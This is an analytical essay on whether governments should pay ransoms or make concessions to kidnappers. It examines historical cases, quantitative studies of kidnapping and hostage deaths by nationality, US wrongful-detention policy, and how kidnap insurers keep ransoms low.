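The Brazilian government conceded every time. Three months after guerrillas exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners, they were still free to plan more kidnappings. In 1970 they seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador, and the government freed prisoners for each. The number rose to 40 for the German in June and 70 for the Swiss in December.

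Each success seems to have encouraged the guerrillas to demand more prisoners, but they may have done so partly because more of their comrades were in prison. The government made mass arrests after every exchange, reportedly detaining 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping.

Uruguay's government refused to release prisoners, and the kidnappings went on. Besides Mitrione and the British ambassador, the Tupamaros took a Brazilian consul and an American agricultural adviser. They held the consul for six months, until his family reportedly paid a ransom, and released the adviser after he had a heart attack. They also kidnapped local politicians to embarrass the government, often without demanding anything, so refusing to bargain could not deter those kidnappings. Private ransoms weakened the policy's effect on other kidnappings.

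Uruguay is a poor test of refusal for another reason. The Tupamaros demanded the release of 150 prisoners in the summer of 1970, just after neighbouring Brazil had given in to kidnappers for the third time. They may have expected Uruguay to do the same. If they did, Brazil's concessions helped to cause kidnappings in Uruguay, even though Uruguay's own government refused to make concessions.

Argentina's government also refused to bargain, and guerrillas there turned to companies in stages. In May 1971 they made a company pay for food for poor neighbourhoods in exchange for releasing a kidnapped executive. In the next case they demanded that the government free prisoners, and that a company rehire dismissed workers and spend $1 million on shoes and school supplies. The government refused and searched for the hideout, and the hostage died during a rescue attempt. In 1972 the guerrillas asked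 a company only for cash, and it paid.

The guerrillas had hesitated to do this earlier because they feared looking like common criminals. Private ransoms were illegal in Argentina, but the government rarely intervened. Foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, so the guerrillas kidnapped local employees instead.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Brazil, which bargained, and in Uruguay and Argentina, which did not. RAND's researchers credited the destruction of the guerrilla groups, because it had happened in all three countries despite their different policies. Turkey and West Germany provide some further support for this explanation.

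| Country | Government's response | What the kidnappers did | How the kidnappings ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Freed prisoners repeatedly | Demanded more prisoners | Mass arrests and torture |
| Uruguay | Refused | Killed Mitrione, held others for months | The army crushed the Tupamaros by mid-1972 |
| Argentina | Refused, while companies paid | Turned to executives | Brutal repression |
| Turkey | Refused | Freed some hostages, killed others | Mass arrests |
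| West Germany | Freed prisoners in 1975, refused in 1977 | Kidnapped again, then killed the hostage | Terrorist numbers fell after imprisoned leaders died |

The five countries show that kidnapping can end whether or not a government bargains, but they are too few to show that bargaining makes no difference. Concessions might have led to several more kidnappings in Brazil, and refusal might have prevented several in Turkey, without changing the broad pattern. The cases are also not independent, because Turkish guerrillas copied the methods of Latin American ones.

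It is also unsurprising that a group stops kidnapping once the state has destroyed it. These cases are less useful to a government that can't yet do that and must decide how to answer a current demand. RAND's researchers did not endorse the repression, which included death squads in Uruguay. Argentina's military went on to attack all opposition to its rule, not just the guerrillas.

The United States reduced kidnapping at home by more lawful means. Criminal gangs often kidnapped people for ransom in the 1920s and 1930s. After the kidnapping and death of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son shocked the country, the government made it a federal crime to take a kidnapping victim across state lines, and lawmakers increased the penalties. Families could still pay ransoms, and the FBI used their contacts with the kidnappers to identify the culprits. According to Jenkins, it eventually caught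 nearly all of them. Professional criminals largely gave up kidnapping.

This supports RAND's conclusion better than the South American cases do, because the police made kidnapping too risky without stopping ransom payments. But their success depended on being able to operate everywhere the kidnappers did, which American police cannot do in Syria or Mali.

### When a foreign government holds the prisoner

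The 2015 directive doesn't apply when a foreign government confirms that it is holding an American. The State Department handles those cases and may arrange an exchange. In December 2022, for example, the United States freed Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer, to get back the basketball player Brittney Griner.

It makes some sense to treat governments differently, because they have courts and some of the Americans they imprison may have committed crimes. But a government that wants a prisoner back can arrest an American on a false charge and offer a trade. The no-concessions rule does not apply if the government admits that it holds the person.

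American presidents have tried to increase the penalties for this practice. In 2022 President Biden issued an executive order declaring a national emergency over hostage-taking and wrongful detention (Federal Register, 2022). On 5 September 2025 President Trump signed another order, *Strengthening Efforts to Protect U.S. Nationals from Wrongful Detention Abroad* (White House, 2025). It lets the secretary of state name a country a "State Sponsor of Wrongful Detention" if, for example, its government ignores a request to release an American whom the secretary has judged wrongfully detained.

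The United States can then impose sanctions, refuse visas, cut aid, restrict exports or stop Americans from using their passports to travel there. The secretary can end the designation if the country frees its American prisoners, changes its policy or leaders, and gives credible assurances for the future. The president can also end it at any time.

In the earlier formula, these measures increase the penalty S. The order contains no measures to reduce the reward, so a country could be sanctioned and still obtain a prisoner exchange. It could even offer to release a prisoner in return for an end to the sanctions.

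Congress gave the policy a statutory basis in December 2025. Newsmax's *Rubio Slams Iran Over Detentions, Urges Americans to Leave* (2026) lists nine countries that lawmakers wanted the secretary of state to consider for designation, including China, Russia and Venezuela. On 27 February 2026 the secretary, Marco Rubio, made Iran the first country designated a state sponsor of wrongful detention. A lawyer for Reza Valizadeh, an Iranian-American journalist imprisoned there, told Hansler that the decision was helpful but probably wouldn't free his client (*Trump administration designates Iran as a state sponsor of wrongful detention*, 2026).

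We will learn little from Iran about whether designation works. It was already under heavy American sanctions, and the United States and Israel attacked it the day after the designation, as reported in JNS's *US names Iran a state sponsor of wrongful detention*. Any later change in how many Americans it detains could result from the war.

Afghanistan became the second country on the list on 9 March. Hansler's *Trump administration designates Afghanistan as state sponsor of wrongful detention* (2026) reports that the Taliban had freed at least four Americans in 2025. One of them, the airline mechanic George Glezmann, went home after the American hostage envoy visited Kabul. RFE/RL's *US Adds Afghanistan To New Blacklist Over Taliban's 'Wrongful Detention' Of Americans* reports that the Taliban denied holding Americans for ransom and said that those detained had broken the law. American officials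 were still criticising the Taliban's detention of foreigners that July, according to Radio Pakistan's *US criticizes Afghan Taliban regime over detention of foreign nationals* (2026). Four months may have been too short for the designation to have an effect.

Russia's release of Stephen Hubbard, a 74-year-old former teacher, on 21 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to recognise a concession. Russian forces captured him in Ukraine in 2022, and a Russian court later sentenced him to nearly seven years in prison as a mercenary. The United States considered him wrongfully detained. Unlike in earlier releases, it gave up no prisoner for him, according to AP's *Russia frees American Stephen Hubbard after over 4 years behind bars*. But five days earlier, Trump had waived sanctions on Russia that Congress had passed by a large majority.

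KJZZ's *Russia releases imprisoned U.S. citizen Stephen Hubbard following Trump's request* (2026) quotes Trump as writing that the United States had not had to give "anything in return". But IBTimes UK's *US Citizen Stephen Hubbard Is Released by Russia* reports that he said in a second post that the talks over Hubbard would have come to a complete halt if the sanctions had gone ahead. If so, the sanctions waiver was a concession, because Russia would not have released Hubbard without it.

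Trump had other reasons to be lenient with Russia, including his hopes for a peace deal in Ukraine, and the Kremlin described the release as humanitarian. So the waiver may not have been in exchange for Hubbard's release. Trump's account could still lead another government to think that holding an American would help it escape sanctions.

Trump's hostage envoy, Adam Boehler, said in February 2026 that the president had brought 175 people home since returning to office. That figure doesn't show what the United States gave in return, or how many other Americans foreign governments detained in the meantime. Citing security, the State Department doesn't publish how many Americans each country holds, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the new penalties are reducing detentions.

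## Whether kidnappers select by nationality, and what happens to the hostages

In 2012 David Cohen, the American under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, said in London that hostage-takers seemed to prefer not to take Americans or Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would get no ransom. If he was right, a government that refuses concessions protects its own citizens, though perhaps only because kidnappers take more French or Spanish people instead.

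Some researchers have tracked whether kidnappings increase after kidnappers win concessions. Others have compared nationalities to see whether kidnappers take more people from countries that pay. The two methods have given different answers. The comparisons also show that jihadists kill American hostages far more often than other Western hostages. If this is because the United States refuses to make concessions, its refusal must prevent many kidnappings to save lives overall.

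### Why the totals settle nothing

The Global Terrorism Database lists kidnappings of 356 Americans, 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans between 1970 and 2016, according to Jenkins. Americans and Britons have the highest totals even though their governments have the clearest policies against concessions.

Hostage totals by nationality can't show whether refusing concessions deters kidnappers, because they don't account for how many people of each nationality were within reach. Suppose a region has 1,000 French residents and 200 Americans, and kidnappers take ten of the French and four of the Americans. The French total is higher, but each American faced twice the risk.

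Britain and France have similar populations, opposite policies and nearly equal totals, but the comparison is still flawed because British and French people go to different places. Jenkins points out that kidnappers in North Africa may take more French citizens simply because more of them are there. A proper comparison would need the number of foreigners of each nationality in each district, and would have to separate aid workers and journalists from diplomats in guarded compounds.

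### Kidnappings after concessions

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to test Cohen's claim without counting travellers. They asked whether kidnappings of a country's citizens increased after kidnappers got what they demanded.

They sorted countries into three groups. The first was the United States and Britain, and the second was the European Union without Britain. The third, which they called the Concessionaires, was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of those ten are also in the EU group, so the results for the two groups are not independent.

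They used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model. A Poisson distribution gives the chance of any number of rare events from their average rate alone. If a country's citizens suffer an average of one kidnapping every two months, 61% of months will have none, 30% will have one and 9% will have two or more.

The model lets that average rate depend on earlier events. In its usual form,

log(rate) = a + bx

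where x measures the kidnappers' recent successes in negotiation, a sets the rate when they have had none, and b measures how strongly success affects later kidnappings. If b is 0.54, each extra unit of success multiplies the rate by about 1.72, which is an increase of 72%.

A change-point is a date when a and b take new values. Without change-points, a sudden rise in kidnapping caused by a war could look like an effect of earlier concessions. The Bayesian method starts with a wide range of possible dates and values and estimates from the data how probable each one is, so the researchers don't have to decide in advance when the pattern changed.

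For 2001 to 2013, Brandt and colleagues estimated that successful demands led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. The United States and Britain reportedly avoided the 87% increase by refusing concessions. The estimates for 1978 to 2013 were lower, between 26% and 57%. According to Jenkins's account of the study, concessions raised the median monthly rate by 80% for the EU group after 2006 and by 72% for the Concessionaires after 2008.

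In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), a release from the researchers' university, Sandler said that Americans would be the leading target whatever their government did. But he thought kidnappers would have taken many more of them if their government had paid ransoms.

An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), supports the main finding. It compared the effects of past concessions, violent endings and deaths, and found that concessions did the most to generate later kidnappings. But both researchers also worked on the study behind the main finding, so this is not an independent check.

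Brandt and colleagues also found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping, which they attributed to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. This seems to conflict with Jenkins's view that destroying the groups matters most, although a group can lose members without being destroyed.

The study's main weakness is that some other factor, such as an armed group's growth, can raise both kidnappings and concessions. A group that conquers more territory will take more hostages and probably collect more ransoms. Change-points can account for a sudden jump in the group's strength, but steady growth could still make concessions look more harmful than they were.

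The groups' records also differ less than their labels suggest.

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with a known concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a known concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| EU without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Concessionaires | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of the Concessionaires. Jenkins thinks that other governments made some of these concessions, and that the Reagan administration made others in its secret dealings over the hostages in Lebanon. After 2001, a kidnapper who knew the figures would have preferred a Spaniard to an American, but would also have known that more than three-quarters of cases involving the Concessionaires' citizens ended without any recorded concession.

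Secret payments probably make the recorded concession rates too low. If a third of the Concessionaires' apparent refusals after 2001 were secret ransom payments, their true concession rate would be about 49%. Mislabelling on that scale could distort estimates of the effects of concessions, and nobody outside the negotiations knows how common secret payments were.

### Kidnapping whoever is there

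Loertscher and Milton (2015), researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubted that jihadists choose victims by nationality at all. For *Held Hostage*, they combined four databases with press reports and academic work to list 1,485 Westerners whom non-state groups kidnapped between January 2001 and July 2015. Their list counts anyone from the 34 countries then in the OECD as a Westerner, including people from Turkey, Japan and South Korea. Jihadist groups took or held 399 of the victims.

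They reasoned that if jihadists had learned which governments pay, kidnappings of those governments' citizens should have grown faster than kidnappings of Westerners in general. Jihadist kidnappings of all Westerners rose from about eight a year in 2001–2009 to about 17 a year in 2010–2014. Kidnappings did not clearly rise faster than that for any of the six most affected nationalities. There was no discernible increase in kidnappings of French citizens, whose government the media often accuse of paying.

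This test could detect only a strong preference. Jihadists took only 42 French citizens in the whole period, an average of about three a year, and seven of those belonged to one family seized in Cameroon in 2013. With numbers that small, jihadists could have come to favour French victims without producing a visible trend. Jihadists accounted for 31% of all French kidnappings, compared with 23% of American and 17% of British ones. That could reflect a preference, or just the number of French people in the parts of Africa where jihadists operate.

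The individual cases are better evidence that kidnappers often take whoever is available. In 2015 gunmen in Nigeria seized Santiago López Mendez, an Argentine agricultural engineer, and seem not to have known where he was from. When he tried to explain, they confused "South America" with "American". Beatrice Stockly, a Swiss missionary, had lived in Timbuktu for several years before armed groups captured the area in 2012 and abducted her. An Algerian newspaper reported that the militants who took 32 European tourists in the Sahara in 2003 had first approached them to steal their vehicles.

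Other kidnappers plan their attacks. In 2001 the Abu Sayyaf Group sent 21 men about 300 miles by sea to raid a Philippine diving resort popular with foreigners. They attacked the wrong resort but still captured three Americans. Al-Qaeda's leaders cared a good deal about nationality. In 2010 Osama bin Laden wanted his North African branch to trade its French hostages for a French withdrawal from Afghanistan rather than for money.

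Nationality can also matter after the kidnapping. Omar Ould Hamma, who abducted three Spanish aid workers in Mauritania in 2009 and sold them to al-Qaeda's North African branch, told reporters that he was a businessman. A kidnapper who sells hostages has a reason to look for nationalities that fetch a high price, even if most kidnappers don't check nationality. Loertscher and Milton found reports of such transfers for only 5% of the jihadists' hostages, though they think the true share is higher.

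In New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), Mellon, Bergen and Sterman reached the same view as Loertscher and Milton. They studied 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. They found no clear link between a government's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and concluded that instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen mattered more. Their totals, like Jenkins's, are flawed because they do not show how many people of each nationality were at risk.

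The databases differ on how many Americans were kidnapped. Sandler counted 84 since 2001, Loertscher and Milton 168 and New America 225. They covered different kinds of kidnapper and slightly different years, but this may not fully explain the gap, because Loertscher and Milton's figures for Italy, France and Britain are all within 12 of New America's, while the American figures differ by 57. New America drew partly on information from Hostage US, a charity that helps American hostages and their families, which may have told it about cases that never reached the press. Loertscher and Milton used only English-language sources and warn that they may have counted too many victims from English-speaking countries. Some of Americans' lead over other nationalities could therefore come from better records.

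### How both answers could be right

A concession could encourage kidnapping in general without affecting whom kidnappers take. Suppose jihadists kidnap 100 Westerners a year, regardless of nationality, and 20 of them are American. European ransoms then make kidnapping more profitable, and the next year the jihadists take 180 Westerners, including 36 Americans. A study of change over time would correctly find that concessions had increased kidnapping. A comparison of nationalities would also correctly find no selection, because Americans would still be 20% of the victims.

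In that case, the American policy would do little for Americans in particular. If a fifth of the hostages were American, and kidnappers got a ransom for none of them but for 70% of the others, they would be paid for 56% of hostages overall. If the United States began paying as often as the other countries, that share would rise to 70%, and kidnappers would have more reason to take any Westerner. Four-fifths of the people protected by the American refusal to pay would therefore be citizens of other countries. By the same reasoning, every European ransom would put Americans in danger.

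The studies still do not fully agree. Brandt and colleagues credited the United States and Britain with holding down kidnappings of their own citizens, which makes sense only if some kidnappers, or the people who buy hostages from them, can identify nationalities and act on that information. Jenkins suspects that geography explains part of their result. Al-Qaeda expanded in former French North Africa after 2001, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Kidnappings of Europeans and ransoms for them would then have risen together, even if no kidnapper chose Europeans because their governments paid.

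I put more weight on the claim that concessions encourage kidnapping in general than on the claim that refusing them protects a country's own citizens. Detentions by governments are different, because officials who arrest a traveller at an airport know the traveller's nationality from the passport. Loertscher and Milton excluded detentions by states, and New America studied only kidnappings by terrorists, militants and pirates, so neither study tests whether hostile governments choose Americans because of what the US government might offer.

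### How often captors kill

Nationality matters once someone is a hostage. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists killed 18 of their 38 American hostages (47%), compared with 12% of their other Western hostages. They killed 32% of their British hostages. New America found that about a quarter of the Americans held by jihadists went free, compared with a third of the Britons and 81% of hostages from the rest of the EU.

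Across all kinds of captor, New America counted 90 murdered hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Captors murdered 18% of the American hostages in its data and about 5% of the others.

The clearest cases involve hostages held by the same captors at the same time. In March 2013 militants in Syria seized two aid workers who were travelling together, Federico Motka, an Italian, and David Haines, a Briton. The Islamic State held them in the same prison. It released Motka in May 2014 and beheaded Haines four months later. New America counted 16 continental Europeans among the Islamic State's hostages in Syria, and the group released 14 of them. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth, Kayla Mueller, died in captivity.

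The share of European hostages who go free suggests that many European governments pay ransoms, though they deny it. Brandt and colleagues' data include a known concession in only 21% of EU cases after 2001, whereas 81% of EU hostages held by jihadists went free. The two figures cover different sets of kidnappings, but jihadists are unlikely to have let so many people go for nothing.

Refusing to pay ransoms can't explain the whole gap between 47% and 12%. Seven of the Americans killed were soldiers captured by the Islamic State's precursors in Iraq, which would probably have killed them whatever Washington's policy on ransoms. Without those seven, the American death rate falls to 11 in 31, or 35%.

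Which group held the hostages also matters. New America counted 15 Americans taken by the Islamic State or its precursors, 13 of whom were murdered. If all 15 are among Loertscher and Milton's 38, other jihadists killed about five of 23, or 22%. The no-concessions policy may still be partly to blame for the Islamic State's killings, since the group's treatment of Europeans suggests that it might have released some of those Americans for ransom too.

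Hostility to the United States is the most obvious rival explanation for the high death rate of American hostages. Jenkins stresses that jihadists wanted revenge on the United States and hoped to demoralise it while it was fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Britain joined those wars and also refuses to pay, so the high death rate of British hostages fits either explanation. France is a better test, because al-Qaeda's North African branch had named France its main enemy. Yet jihadists released 69% of their French hostages and killed a share only slightly above the 15% average for all Westerners. In the French case, hostility alone did not produce a death rate as high as the American one, although jihadists may have hated the United States more.

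A willingness to pay can't save every hostage, because captors sometimes prefer killing them to collecting a ransom. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an article in favour of paying, describes the murder of a French hostage named Gourdel. His captors could have expected a large sum, given France's reputation for paying, but they used his death in a video denouncing the coalition against the Islamic State.

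The jihadists carried out 73% of their killings of Westerners within 30 days of the kidnapping, which left little time for a negotiation to fail. Some of those captors had probably decided to kill from the start. Others may have seen no reason to wait because they knew Washington would not pay.

Jenkins notes that captors holding hostages of several nationalities may kill Americans to put pressure on the governments that might pay. The death rate among American hostages would then depend partly on European ransoms, so we couldn't use it to predict what would happen if every government refused to pay.

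The 12% death rate for other Westerners is also skewed by the inclusion of 77 Turks whom the Islamic State took in 2014 and later released together. Without them, the rate would be about 15%. These adjustments suggest that refusal makes a hostage's death more likely, but by much less than the raw gap of 35 percentage points.

### France after 2010

A change in one government's policy is a better test than a comparison between countries, because the nationality of the hostages stays the same. In 2010 France tried and failed to rescue Michel Germaneau, an aid worker held by al-Qaeda's North African branch, which then murdered him. President Nicolas Sarkozy called the raid a major turning point. Afterwards, according to New America, France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues.

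Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data came after the raid. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman conclude that the tougher policy led to more deaths. But jihadists were also taking many more hostages by then. More than half of the jihadist kidnappings of Westerners that Loertscher and Milton recorded for 2001–2014 happened in 2010 or later. If French deaths had followed the same pattern, we would expect eight or nine of the 16 in the later years, and chance could account for the other three or four.

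The shift also combined refusing ransoms with using force. Besides Germaneau, four hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for real or threatened raids, so at least five of the 12 deaths had more to do with raids than with unpaid ransoms. France also paid the Islamic State in 2014, so it had not stopped paying ransoms. The French record is therefore stronger evidence that rescues endanger hostages than that refusing to pay does.

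Rescue attempts are risky for hostages of any nationality. Loertscher and Milton found that eight of 42 Westerners (19%) died during attempts to rescue them from jihadists, compared with 5% for other captors. In 2014 American forces raided a site in Yemen where al-Qaeda was holding an American, Luke Somers, and a South African, Pierre Korkie. Both hostages died. Korkie's captors had been due to release him within hours for a ransom of $200,000.

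### How much kidnapping must fall

The number of hostages who die is the number of kidnappings multiplied by the share of hostages whom captors kill. Refusing concessions may reduce kidnappings but raise the share of hostages killed. In that case, it would reduce deaths only if kidnappings fell enough to offset the higher death rate.

Suppose governments that make concessions face 100 kidnappings, and captors kill 12 of the hostages. If refusal alone raised the death rate to 47%, kidnappings would have to fall by 74%, to about 26, to keep the number of deaths at 12.

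Brandt and colleagues' estimates imply a smaller fall. If concessions increase kidnappings by 64%, ending concessions would cut kidnappings by 39%, from 100 to 61. If concessions increase kidnappings by 87%, they would fall by 47%, to about 53. The next table applies both estimates to different death rates.

| Death rate under refusal | Deaths if kidnappings fall by 39% | Deaths if kidnappings fall by 47% | Fall needed to keep deaths at 12 |
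|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (all American hostages of jihadists) | 29 | 25 | 74% |
| 35% (without the seven soldiers) | 21 | 19 | 66% |
| 22% (rough figure without the Islamic State) | 13 | 12 | 45% |
| 15% (an invented lower rate) | 9 | 8 | 20% |

The first row overstates the harm that refusal does, because it counts every extra American death as an effect of the policy. In the third row, the two effects roughly cancel out. Refusal saves hostages' lives on balance only if it multiplies the death rate by less than about 1.6 to 1.9.

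The table may also overstate the benefits of refusal. It assumes that Brandt and colleagues measured an effect of concessions and not just the growth of armed groups. It also assumes that one government's refusal would achieve the whole reduction. If kidnappers can't tell nationalities apart, it would achieve only a fraction of that reduction while other countries kept paying.

Captivity also harms hostages who survive. Even in the first row, refusal prevents 39 to 47 people from being kidnapped, some of whom would have been held for months or years. Someone who gave enough weight to that suffering could favour refusal even though more hostages died.

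The calculation also leaves out the people armed groups kill using ransom money. In the first row, refusal leads to 13 to 17 more hostage deaths. If the ransoms from 100 kidnappings paid for attacks that killed more people than that, refusing would still save lives overall. Whether they do depends on how much the group relies on ransoms. Al-Qaeda's North African branch relied on them far more than the Islamic State did. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) puts ransoms at no more than 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

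### Present and future victims

Many people once saw paying a ransom as a religious duty. Friars in Spain specialised in negotiating and delivering ransoms, and churches in American ports collected "redemption money" for sailors captured by pirates. Jenkins observes that Americans have since come to see payment as dishonourable and weak.

The moral case for paying starts from the Colombian Constitutional Court's point that the hostage is in danger now, while a future kidnapping may never happen. If one does, someone other than the payer will have chosen to commit it. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman add the practical argument that governments can attack a group's finances in ways that don't lead to a hostage's death, and that negotiations can help them trace the kidnappers.

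Defenders of refusing to pay ransoms reply that future victims matter as much as the current hostage. They argue that a government that pays for a hostage whose parents are on television favours people who can attract attention. Many of the people harmed later are not Western travellers. Most kidnapping victims are local people, whose governments may have no means of getting them back. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy.

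We could also ask which policy people would choose before they knew whether they would be kidnapped. Suppose an aid worker faces a one in 1,000 chance of being kidnapped if governments pay, and captors kill 12% of hostages. Her risk of dying as a hostage is then 12 in 100,000. If refusal cuts kidnappings by 45% but raises the share of hostages killed to 47%, her risk is about 26 in 100,000, so she should want her government to pay. If refusal cuts kidnappings by the same amount but raises the share killed only to 20%, her risk is 11 in 100,000, so she should want her government to refuse.

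In the second case, a government could tell a hostage that it was following the rule she would have chosen herself. That is a better answer than saying that it must sacrifice her for others. But the aid worker's choice ignores the villagers whom an armed group uses ransom money to attack, and they never accepted the risks of working abroad.

Refusing to pay ransom is hardest to justify when other governments pay. An American hostage may then die because of a policy whose benefits European ransoms have largely cancelled. But if every government waited for the others to stop paying first, none would ever refuse.

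Jenkins avoids part of the dilemma by separating the duties of governments from those of families. He thinks the American government should not pay ransoms, but he has helped in cases where private ransoms freed hostages, and he sees no contradiction. In his view, the government's job is to catch kidnappers, which doesn't stop others from trying to save a life. But kidnappers can buy weapons with a private ransom just as they can with a government one, and this approach doesn't help a hostage whose family and employer can't afford to pay.

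## Limiting ransoms instead of banning them: insurance and piracy

Insurance can cover a ransom that a family or employer couldn't otherwise afford. It might also encourage kidnappers to look for insured people and demand more money for them. Anja Shortland argues that insurers at Lloyd's of London, which she says writes or reinsures all kidnap cover, have largely avoided this by keeping ransoms low and payment slow. Their approach is the main alternative to a ban because it is meant to make kidnapping unprofitable while still letting families pay.

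### How insurers keep ransoms down

Shortland's *Governing kidnap for ransom* (2016) starts from insurers' interests. If kidnapping becomes very profitable, more criminals take it up and claims increase. Premiums then rise until customers stop buying insurance. If kidnappers are violent or hold people for a long time, companies leave the area.

Conversable Economist's *The economics of kidnap insurance* (2017) reprints some of her cases. In one, kidnappers seized the owner of a Mexican company, demanded $1 million and threatened to mutilate him. A consultant provided under his insurance knew that earlier cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The hostage's brother, the only person who dealt with the kidnappers, offered $40,000 and said the firm was short of cash. He then raised the offer in ever smaller steps. After 16 days the hostage's wife pawned her rings to bring the total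 to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted. In Yemen, captors who demanded $500,000 for an aid worker settled after 36 days for a village generator.

Kidnappers may infer from the shrinking steps that they have little to gain by waiting. A gang that has already spent 25 on an abduction will accept 20 if holding out would cost more than it would bring. It then loses 5 overall and has no reason to try again. Shortland thinks the final ransom should leave kidnappers with no economic profit.

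Shortland's *Held to ransom* (2019) describes the other rules. Employers don't tell their staff about the insurance, so a hostage can't reveal it. A relatively poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary, negotiates with the kidnappers. Negotiators never raise their offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would repeat the threat and make it more violent. The insurer reimburses the client for what it paid, as RUSI explains, so the client normally has to find the cash first. That should make a plea of poverty more convincing.

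A ban is meant to lower p, the payment rate in the earlier formula. Insurers leave p high, and may even raise it, but they reduce the ransom R and increase the kidnappers' costs.

| Insurers' practice | Term it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the cover secret | Lowers R | Kidnappers don't expect an insurer's money |
| Slow bargaining by experts | Lowers R, raises c | The gang guards the hostage for longer and gets less |
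| Reimbursement after payment | Lowers R | The client can offer only the cash it can raise |
| Shared norms against overpaying | Lowers R in later cases | The next gang expects a small ransom |
| Security advice | Raises c and q | Victims are harder to seize, and gangs more likely to face punishment |

Suppose every victim pays, and a gang's costs and expected penalty come to 30. If slow bargaining adds 10 to its costs, a ransom of 40 leaves it with no profit. But if one victim in five panics and pays 200, the average ransom rises to 72 and kidnapping becomes very profitable. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* blames such panicked payments for attracting new kidnappers in 1970s Argentina. The payments culminated in a $60 million ransom for Jorge Born, the highest known in modern times.

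Insurers therefore have to stop one another from overpaying. About 20 firms at Lloyd's compete to sell kidnap cover. They can't enforce a contract against overpaying, because ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a negotiator hadn't negotiated properly. Shortland wrote for Good Authority that Lloyd's can instead exclude a firm that breaks the shared rules, and that a firm outside Lloyd's lacks the confidential information needed to price the cover. Cyber insurers have not built comparable institutions, according to RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*.

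Shortland reports that about 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnapping come back safely. This is good evidence that hard bargaining rarely gets insured hostages killed, but weaker evidence that insurance reduces kidnapping. She also writes that "for many years" gangs in the Niger Delta returned hostages within a week for around $10,000, so low ransoms kept hostages safe there without ending kidnapping.

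Some of the prevention also involves paying potential kidnappers. Insurers put clients in touch with security consultants, who know which chief, warlord or rebel group controls an area. The client may then pay for protection indirectly, for example by hiring a particular guard company or taxi firm. If whoever controls the area would otherwise kidnap the client's staff, the payment is itself a concession to extortion. Kidnappings may then fall because regular payments have replaced ransoms, as they did for Colombian ranchers who paid the guerrillas' taxes.

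### When a family gains from insurance

*Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes* (Fink and Pingle, 2014) models a self-interested kidnapper and family who have complete knowledge, so the kidnapper knows about any insurance. In the model, a risk-averse family, one that would accept a small certain cost to avoid the chance of a large loss, gains from insurance as long as the insurance doesn't make kidnapping too much more likely.

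Suppose a family has a 10% chance of having to pay a ransom of 60. Its average loss is 6, but it would pay up to 8 for full cover to avoid losing 60 at once. An insurer that only broke even would charge 6, so the family would gain. If the cover attracted kidnappers and raised the risk to 12%, the premium would be 7.2 and the family would still gain. At 14% the premium would be 8.4, and the family would be better off without insurance. The increase in risk that cancels the gain is smaller than these figures imply, because no policy can make up for the captivity itself.

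In Fink and Pingle's model, families should insure fully if doing so leaves the risk of kidnapping unchanged, and partially if it raises the risk. This helps explain why policies require secrecy. If kidnappers can't tell who has insurance, buying it doesn't make a family a more attractive target. Open Briefing's *Kidnap, Ransom and Extortion and Crisis Solution* adds that ransoms are usually lower and negotiations quicker when captors don't know about the insurance.

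Insurance can also save hostages whose families couldn't otherwise pay enough to satisfy a kidnapper willing to kill. Suppose that out of 100 kidnappings, 10 hostages die because their families can't raise enough money. If insurance cut the death rate to 5%, it would save lives as long as the number of kidnappings less than doubled. Fink and Pingle conclude that insurance may reduce deaths if it doesn't increase the risk of kidnapping too much, but their theory can't establish how much it increases that risk in practice.

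### Britain's rule on terrorist ransoms

Section 42 of Britain's Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 bans insurers from reimbursing terrorist ransoms, so they cannot play this role when the captors are terrorists. The ban, set out in *Amendments of or relating to the Terrorism Act 2000*, covers money or property that someone has handed over or will hand over in response to a demand made "wholly or partly for the purposes of terrorism".

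An insurer therefore can't advance the money either. The word "partly" means the offence also covers cases where the captors have mixed motives. The offence depends on the purpose of the demand, so it can apply even if the group is not officially listed as a terrorist organisation.

According to the government's explanatory notes, *Part 6*, the offence also covers reinsurers and transactions abroad and carries up to 14 years in prison. A court can order forfeiture of the amount the insurer paid. The rule applies to policies that predate the Act, but not to ransoms handed over before 27 November 2014, the day the government announced its plan.

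The mistaken idea that the Act bans kidnap insurance itself goes back to the bill's passage through Parliament. In Hansard's *Counter-Terrorism and Security Bill Debate* (2014), the opposition spokesman David Hanson said the clause made it a crime to take out ransom insurance, although the minister, James Brokenshire, had just explained that the clause concerned reimbursement. When Hanson also asked whether it covered Somali pirates, Brokenshire answered that the aim was to keep money from terrorist groups.

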